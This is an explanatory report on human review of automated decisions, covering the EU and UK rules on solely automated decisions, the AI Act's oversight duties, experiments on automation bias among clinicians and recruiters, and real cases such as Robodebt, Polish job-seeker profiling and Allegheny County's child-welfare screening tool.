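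Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the years in question and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension matters to a driver who depends on the app for a living, though it can fairly be treated as less serious than a permanent one. Uber has appealed, and by October 2026 no court had issued a final judgment. Sterling notes that large fines on technology companies are often reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

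The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision does little to settle how much would have been enough. An earlier Dutch case came closer to that question. Uber said its staff had reviewed the accounts of drivers it deactivated for alleged fraud, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands, argues that the company also violates Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. A single trip matters far less than a lost account, so a court might have to consider the combined effect of thousands of small decisions.

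### A proposed change that is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. For the employer with 500 applicants, it would no longer matter that its recruiter could have read all the applications in 42 hours.

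EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states' governments appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The amendment had not become law by late October 2026. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Parliament's work on the proposal had at one point been halted by a split in its largest political group, according to the Swedish business federation (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*).

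The package is sometimes confused with the similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate measure that became law in July 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That measure changes the AI Act but not Article 22.

### The United Kingdom's different route

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

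- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the extent of any profiling is relevant to whether the human involvement was meaningful.
- Article 22B keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data.
- Article 22C sets the safeguards for all significant solely automated decisions. The deployer must give people information about the decision and enable them to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
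- Article 22D lets the government make regulations on, among other things, what counts as meaningful human involvement.

In the EU, a company may make a solely automated decision only if one of the exceptions applies. The main change in the UK is that a company generally no longer needs an exception, provided it has the safeguards in place and otherwise complies with data protection law. Some employers could still unexpectedly face the stricter limits on sensitive data, which apply if their software uses a CV's mention of a disability or a trade-union post.

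A British employer could therefore let software reject the 480, provided that it told them about the decisions and offered a human review. This improves on the EU's approach in some ways, since an applicant who knows that software rejected her can at least ask a person to look again, whereas a company that uses a token reviewer to avoid the EU's rules may tell her nothing. If 5% of the 480 asked, the recruiter would have 24 more files to read, which would take two hours. However, the applicant has to request the review herself, often without knowing how she compared with anyone else, and the company may have filled the job before it answers her.

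The UK regulator, the ICO, found that many employers had not recognised that they were making automated decisions. Most of those it examined thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

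A single hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions. The ICO says that an employer who wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions must involve a human in the decision on every candidate, not only on those who score highly. Having people choose the software's criteria and weights is not enough, because they do so long before anyone applies and cannot influence a particular result. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said that they automated rejections entirely.

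By the same reasoning, DWP's automatic approvals of Universal Credit advances are more likely to fall under these rules than its refusals, which staff decide.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a more demanding approach. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it argued that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make involvement meaningful. The reviewer should be independent of the system's output and well enough informed to reach an objective view. Crick adds that the reviewer needs enough time to act on that view.

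The committee's standard would be difficult to meet even for the top 20 applicants. The recruiter knows the software ranked them above 480 others, and she may read the highest-ranked file first and most favourably. Hiding the order from her would help, as DWP hides its risk scores from reviewers. The committee also recommended a new AI law, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These proposals to the government do not change what employers must do now.

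### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. It classes this kind of recruitment software as high-risk, but its duties for such software will not apply until December 2027. They will apply alongside the GDPR, so an employer that complies with the AI Act could still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 of the Act mainly applies to the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use.

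The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

For most systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

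Some of these abilities are easier to provide than others. A provider can add an override button and test that it works. It can also warn the recruiter about automation bias, but knowing about a bias may not prevent it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation,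 lists as a user right. This duty would cover all 500 applicants, including the 20 whose files the recruiter reads, so it closes much of the gap Levitina found in the GDPR, where adding a human reviewer can remove the duty to tell people about the software.

The division of work between provider and deployer depends on information passing from one to the other. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, examine recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The seller of the recruitment system is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The employer then knows even less than the seller, so its recruiters can hardly understand the system's limitations.

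The screen that shows only 20 applicants looks like a design fault under Article 14, because the recruiter cannot reverse a low ranking if she cannot open the other 480 files. The provider could fix this by adding a button that shows all the applicants. But Article 14 does not generally require her to press it, because it concerns the overseer's ability to intervene, whereas Article 22 depends on what a person actually did.

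Once the button exists, the recruiter's choices have different legal results.

| What she does with the 480 | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all with one click, unread | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards | Can comply, since she was able to open and override any of them |
| Reads a random 30 and rejects the rest unread | The other 450 rejections remain solely automated | The other 450 applicants still need the safeguards | Helps her to notice faults in the ranking |
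| Considers each file and can change the result | Outside the prohibition | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions | Goes further than the Act usually requires |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for considering each file. At one minute per file, the recruiter would need a full working day for all 480. In that minute she might notice that the software had misread a date or overlooked a qualification, or she might only glance at the score and agree with it.

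## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

A recruiter with one minute per file has to find the few wrong outputs among many right ones. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that people do this sort of work badly. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, whose designers considered human operators unreliable and automated as much as they could. This left operators with the tasks the designers could not automate, mostly watching the machinery and, when it failed, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

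Automation makes both taking over and monitoring harder. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses practice, yet she has to take over in unusual conditions that the machinery couldn't handle, so she needs more skill than before. She also needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from as early as 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, suggests considering this before relying on a driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

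An office reviewer has more to look at than someone monitoring a dial that never moves, but the system's answer is already on her screen, and she may be tempted to accept it without checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, quotes a formal definition of automation bias that includes omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. A benefits reviewer makes an omission error if she pays a claim with a forged payslip that the software passed, and a commission error if she refuses an honest claim that it flagged.

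### Measuring a reviewer

As in the earlier benefits example, two numbers describe a reviewer's performance: the share of the system's errors that she catches, and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. She can raise the first just by objecting more often, but then the second rises too. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from her general willingness to object. The usual measure of the ability is

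*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs overturned)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.64 and 95% becomes +1.64. A reviewer who objects at random has a *d′* of 0, however often she objects.

In the table below, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | *d′* | Wrong decisions after review |
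|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 95 |
| Eager to object | 79% | 20% | 1.6 | 201 |
| Objects at random | 20% | 20% | 0 | 260 |
| More skilled | 79% | 5% | 2.5 | 66 |

The eager reviewer is no better than the cautious one at telling good outputs from bad. She catches 29 more errors but also overturns 135 more sound decisions, so the total number of mistakes more than doubles. Telling a cautious reviewer to be more sceptical may just turn her into the eager one. That can still be worthwhile if a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is in cancer screening.

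### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias with AI. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

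When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The inexperienced radiologists thus rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. They did somewhat better than the random reviewer in the table, despite the similar rates, because BI-RADS has several categories and someone who rejects a wrong rating can still choose another wrong one. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the 40 mammograms correctly, while someone who accepted every suggestion would rate 28 correctly. A very experienced radiologist would rate 28 or 29 correctly.

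*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice, since the AI was simulated and nearly a third of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The figures also compare how radiologists performed with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how they would have done with none.

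AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Working alone, the readers found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, but with the tool they found only 39% of them. The misses with the tool were omission errors. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these images slightly less intently when they used the tool, but the change from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is so small that it can hardly explain the whole drop in detection.

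The tool's false alarms, however, did no harm on average. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, but only two did with it, even though it had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for those areas, 35%, 35% and 10%, may have reassured the readers. Everyone read without the tool first, so practice could also explain some of the changes.

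A crossover experiment with knee scans had a much better result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 MRI scans twice, once with a model's diagnosis and once without, to judge whether a ligament had torn. Some started with the model and others without it, so that practice would not favour either condition. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the model. The model alone was right on about 91% of the same scans, so the clinicians and model together outperformed either one alone.

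In the published breakdown of the 8,000 readings, clinicians gave the right answer in about 67% of the cases where the model was wrong, and the wrong answer in less than 1% of the cases where it was right. Without the model, they had answered correctly in about 77% of the cases it got wrong, so its mistakes made them somewhat less accurate. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the model's wrong diagnosis. But in 833 readings, a clinician corrected a mistake after seeing the model's correct diagnosis. In later interviews with 20 of the clinicians, all denied that the model had misled them.

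A benefits reviewer who matched these rates would be useful even with the very accurate system described earlier, which gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, because she would correct about 13 errors and introduce six or seven. The knee clinicians had some advantages, though. The researchers had shown them examples of right and wrong diagnoses beforehand, and the screen displayed how reliable each diagnosis was. The model also often failed on scans that clinicians could read correctly by themselves. Two of the researchers worked for an AI company, and three held a patent on the model.

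False alarms had a different effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers became far less likely to call a scan normal when the AI had wrongly marked it, while very experienced readers were unaffected. The next table compares how often people were right on cases the AI got wrong.

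| Cases the AI got wrong | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers it missed on mammograms | 71% | 39% |
| Normal mammograms it wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |
| Knee scans | about 77% | about 67% |
| Brain scans it wrongly marked, inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| Brain scans it wrongly marked, very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |

### Resisting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a system that is better than they are. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, short descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Each clinician made five choices without a recommendation and 12 with one. Two-thirds of the recommendations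 were for a drug scored 1 and a third were for a drug scored 0, so a clinician who followed all of them would have averaged 0.667.

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them. They averaged 0.384 with correct recommendations, an increase that could easily be due to chance, but incorrect recommendations lowered the average to 0.299. The clinicians were just as confident after an incorrect recommendation as after a correct one. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, agreement with five specialists from the north-eastern United States, which does not measure whether patients get better.

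The experiment also tested explanations. Some recommendations came with four features of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, and others with prescribing rules of thumb, such as choosing a sedating drug for a patient who cannot sleep. Others had an empty "placebo" explanation or none at all. No kind of explanation made correct recommendations significantly more useful. Incorrect recommendations with the four features produced the lowest score, 0.262, which was clearly worse than having no recommendation. The differences between explanations were too small to show that this one was worse than the others.

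A later experiment had a similar result with images. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases, some with help from a deliberately biased AI model. The biased model made their diagnoses less accurate, and image-based explanations did not reduce the harm. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it shows her that the system is wrong, and a highlighted area on an X-ray may look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong.

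The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop a system from discriminating in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, based on details such as age, education, gender, nationality and an interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

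One group worked without AI. A second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants resisted advice from both models, and followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system even when it performs better.

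Although participants often disagreed with the AI, its advice still shifted their choices in the direction of its bias. Participants without AI tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also increased discrimination against Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. A manager who looked only at override rates might have missed the AI's influence. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

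Interviews with 13 of the participants partly explain these results. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, but the experiment, like many offices, provided neither.

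### Whether the combination beats the system alone

There are now so many experiments that the overall pattern matters more than individual results. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses when the AI alone outperforms the person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured the average loss at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), based on more than 300 results.

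The more recent *AutoAnalysis* (2026) also found a loss. It is a meta-analysis that AI agents update by finding new experiments, checking whether they qualify and adding their results. By October 2026, its estimate of the loss was 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so this doesn't establish that reviewers are getting worse, but it gives no sign that newer AI has solved the problem.

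We would expect a loss from the arithmetic in the benefits example. But the knee experiment shows that people can improve on a system more accurate than they are if they make different mistakes and mostly know when to defer to it. The averages also count all mistakes equally. In most of these experiments, a reviewer who made five trivial errors but stopped one disaster would lower the score, even though an organisation might want such a reviewer.

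### Experiments with language models

Most of the experiments above used systems that give a label or a score. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer, which might make a reviewer more likely to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly.

Early results suggest that automation bias persists when people use language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment, 20 trainee radiologists assessed cases of possible breast cancer. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as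 high among the more senior trainees. With so few participants, the true effect of seniority could be much smaller. The trainees also read descriptions of the images instead of viewing them.

Neither experiment separates the effect of fluent writing from the effect of the advice itself. To do that, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in two forms, as a bare label and as a persuasive paragraph.

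### Why the results differ

Experience with the task usually protects people, though not completely. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear infections, the AI's mistakes misled medical students most and had less effect on doctors with more years of practice. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience were also less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI gave the right one. Specialists in the knee experiment made few mistakes, but 14 of the 33 they did make were due to the model's errors.

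In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning made choices that matched the recommendation 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were more confident but slightly less accurate. In signal detection terms, they were more willing to object but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Since the recommendations were better on average than the clinicians' own choices, this scepticism made their decisions worse.

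These experiments did not compare reviewers under tight and generous deadlines, though time pressure surely matters. In the knee experiment, clinicians without training in sports medicine cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds when they had the model, while the specialists' time barely changed. Although they read faster, the non-specialists' accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5%. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on selecting job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they checked the system's output. An employer that uses all the time saved to give each recruiter more files may therefore lose some of the benefit.

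Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a good system. About 9% of the diagnoses in the knee experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the 2023 mammography experiment and 47% in the 2026 one. Researchers need many errors to get reliable results from a few hundred cases, but a high rate of problems may change how people read the images. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study that effect and the effect of AI support, using mammograms from a group of women half of whom had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

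Vigilance research suggests that people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rare. However, a system that is wrong a third of the time may put reviewers on guard only if they notice its mistakes, and the radiologists in the 2023 experiment had no feedback. The catch rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many errors reviewers would catch in a system that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases.

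### Remedies

A common proposal is to show reviewers how confident the system is. The EDPS calls for confidence scores, and Dratsch suggested them after the mammography experiment. The knee experiment gave clinicians confidence levels based on the model's measured accuracy, and the researchers warned them about low-confidence diagnoses. Those diagnoses still misled clinicians more often than the others did. In the middle of the model's output range, where it was least certain, clinicians did worse with its diagnosis than without it.

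Hiding doubtful outputs may work better than labelling them. The knee researchers estimated what would have happened if the model had given no diagnosis for the 16 most doubtful scans out of 200. The model would have misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132, and only 27 of the 833 helpful corrections would have been lost. Total mistakes would have dropped from 290 to 265, or 8.6%, which is a modest improvement for an easy change. These figures are estimates because the researchers substituted each clinician's earlier unaided answer instead of running the experiment again. They also chose which scans to hide using the same data.

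*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 study, extended the idea by adding a second model that decides when to withhold the first one's advice. This helped when the human was better than the AI, as expected, because withholding advice from a weaker reviewer removes help she needs. The study also used simulated people instead of real clinicians.

Training and warnings have a weaker record. The knee clinicians had training and still followed some wrong diagnoses. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment knew which model could lead them to discriminate, but followed it as often as the fair one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Better training, such as long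 practice with immediate feedback on real errors, might still help. But a general warning about automation bias, which is roughly what the AI Act requires, probably changes little by itself.

The reviewer can also decide before she sees the system's answer. This should stop the answer from influencing how she reads the file, although she can still abandon a correct judgment afterwards. But she has to do the whole task herself, so the system saves much less time than it was meant to. DWP goes further and never shows its reviewers a risk score.

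There is little direct evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review, found that the reviews it covered mostly recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked. It mentions one experiment on "cognitive forcing", or designing a screen so that people have to think before they accept advice, for instance by answering first. In a live ultrasound test described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators decided whether patients needed a biopsy, then decided again after seeing an AI's assessment. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing it and 69.2% after. The AI neither helped them nor misled them much, but they all examined the same five patients, and no group saw the AI's answer first.

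Recording both judgments is useful even if the order makes no difference. Once an organisation learns the right answers, it can use records of the reviewer's initial decision, the system's output and her final decision to count how often the output corrected her and how often it misled her. The knee researchers could separate their 833 corrections from their 132 misleading cases only because they had each clinician's unaided answers.

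Nearly all these experiments use wrong outputs, many of them planted, to measure how people respond. Hardly any test whether regularly planting errors and giving feedback on them makes reviewers more careful.

### What a short task leaves out

Reviewers might do better at work than in an experiment. A radiologist in a hospital can compare a mammogram with last year's images, ask a colleague or order another scan, and a patient will suffer if she is wrong. A participant reading 200 scans for a researcher has fewer of these resources and less reason to use them. The antidepressant experiment, for example, offered participants a $20 gift card and used imaginary patients.

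Reviewers might also do worse in deployment than in experiments, which usually protect them from interruptions, quotas and managers who dislike overrides. Experiments also tend to use carefully selected inputs. In one live ultrasound test, the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on which operator held the probe. This source of error would not appear if everyone assessed the same stored images.

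Short tasks reveal least about Bainbridge's point on lost skill. The clinicians in these experiments had learned to read scans without the software, and many had done so for years. Someone who trains with AI from the start may never develop the same ability to notice its errors, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon, or even two sessions six weeks apart, cannot show whether this happens.

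## What human review did in real deployments

Five real deployments give some idea of how reviewers cope with the deadlines, targets and managers that experiments leave out. Three are from public administration, one from road testing and one from a war. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, one of the five, reviewers corrected many of the software's mistakes.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the system divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate did not match the reported income, the system automatically raised a debt.

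Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as if she had hidden $13,000 of earnings while on benefits.

According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department had previously used averaging only rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Robodebt was meant to apply it to more than 850,000 possible overpayments and collect over $1 billion. Staff still worked on the scheme, but none of them had to check the calculation before it was used, so there is no override rate to measure.

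People could appeal to a tribunal, which struck down the use of averaging in many cases. The scheme continued despite these rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the method that produced it.

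The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The settlement covered about 430,000 debts and more than $720 million in repayments. In 2023 the Commission found that averaging was inconsistent with social security law and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

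A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the report's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human reviewer would have helped only if they had more information than the software. With only the yearly total, a reviewer could have confirmed that the division by 26 was correct, but would have needed payslips to discover that the woman in the example owed nothing. The method was also unlawful, which checking its results could not have fixed.

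### Profiling job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Every case had a reviewer. A counsellor interviewed the job seeker and entered the answers, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights.

The questions sounded open, but the software accepted only preset answers. A question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from job seekers to prevent abuse. A job seeker could therefore describe her situation at length without knowing which answer the counsellor had picked.

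The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Counsellors could change a profile they disagreed with, and the figure usually cited is that they did so in 0.58% of cases. They are unlikely to have thought the software was right in all the others, since in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some managers also discouraged or forbade overrides.

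The override rate may also understate the counsellors' influence. Counsellors chose among the preset answers, so one who wanted someone to get more help could pick an answer with a better score. The statistics would not count this as an override, because the software would produce the profile the counsellor wanted.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that gathered statistics from 100 job centres, recommended giving unemployed people a right to appeal against their profile. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the tool in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law what data it could use. The government eventually scrapped the tool, which had stayed in use despite the counsellors' low opinion of it.

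### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave the call screeners at its child-welfare hotline a tool to help them decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to predict whether the child will be the subject of another report or be removed from home, and shows the screener a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory". The screener can then decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

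The county later discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the exceptions made it possible to study how screeners handled real errors.

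Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have noticed the danger without the tool's help. The investigations generally supported their judgment. Social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, but to only 15% of the other families in the same range.

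Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those the fault had mislabelled, but they still investigated the other 57%. Outside the highest range of scores, they were not much better at spotting scores that were too high, so the fault probably led to investigations of some families who would otherwise have been left alone.

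The screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but the kinds of reports they chose changed. Among reports that the tool would correctly label mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves, including the data that the tool had misread as zeros. They had time to do this, and they had done the job without a score before 2016. It is uncertain whether screeners who started after the tool arrived would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same worry about lost skill.

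The study is limited because it mostly treats the recalculated score as the right answer, although that score is only another prediction and could be wrong even when the tool worked as intended. The evidence from social workers helps, but it covers only families the county investigated.

The 2020 study found that the tool's arrival did not significantly change the gap between Black and white children. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. The gap in investigation rates was 9% with the screeners and would have been 20% with the tool alone. The screeners' effect on accuracy was less clear, and the smaller gap is an improvement only if they did not achieve it by missing children in danger.

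### What an override rate can show

Polish counsellors overrode 0.58% of profiles, while the Allegheny screeners overrode 34% of the mandatory labels. These rates alone don't show which group reviewed more carefully, because a low rate can come from an accurate system or an idle reviewer, and a high rate can come from a bad system, a good reviewer or a stubborn one.

An override rate becomes more useful once someone has estimated how often the system is wrong. The rate is made up of two parts:

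*R* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *R* is the override rate and *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. As in the earlier benefits example, *d* is the share of errors caught and *f* is the share of sound outputs overturned. Since *f* cannot be less than zero, *d* cannot be more than *R*/*e*, so the override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could have caught. The next table shows this limit for the Polish rate.

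| If the software was wrong in | Counsellors' overrides caught at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of cases | all of the errors |
| 1% of cases | 58% |
| 5% of cases | 12% |
| 20% of cases | 3% |

The counsellors' overrides could have caught most of the software's mistakes only if it made extremely few. That seems unlikely for a tool that judged people's job prospects from preset answers. The calculation leaves out corrections that counsellors made by choosing different answers, and it assumes that there was a right profile for each person. Which profile was right is partly a political question, because the profiles were used to ration help.

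An override rate doesn't show that reviewers caught any errors. Even at a rate of 34%, every override could have been a mistake. The Allegheny figures are encouraging because screeners overrode wrong labels more often than right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues needed the corrected scores to learn this, and the county could calculate those only after finding the fault.

Override rates, like the experimental averages, give every case equal weight. A safety driver could take over from a self-driving car hundreds of times, mostly for good reasons, and still fail to do so the one time someone's life depends on it.

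### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

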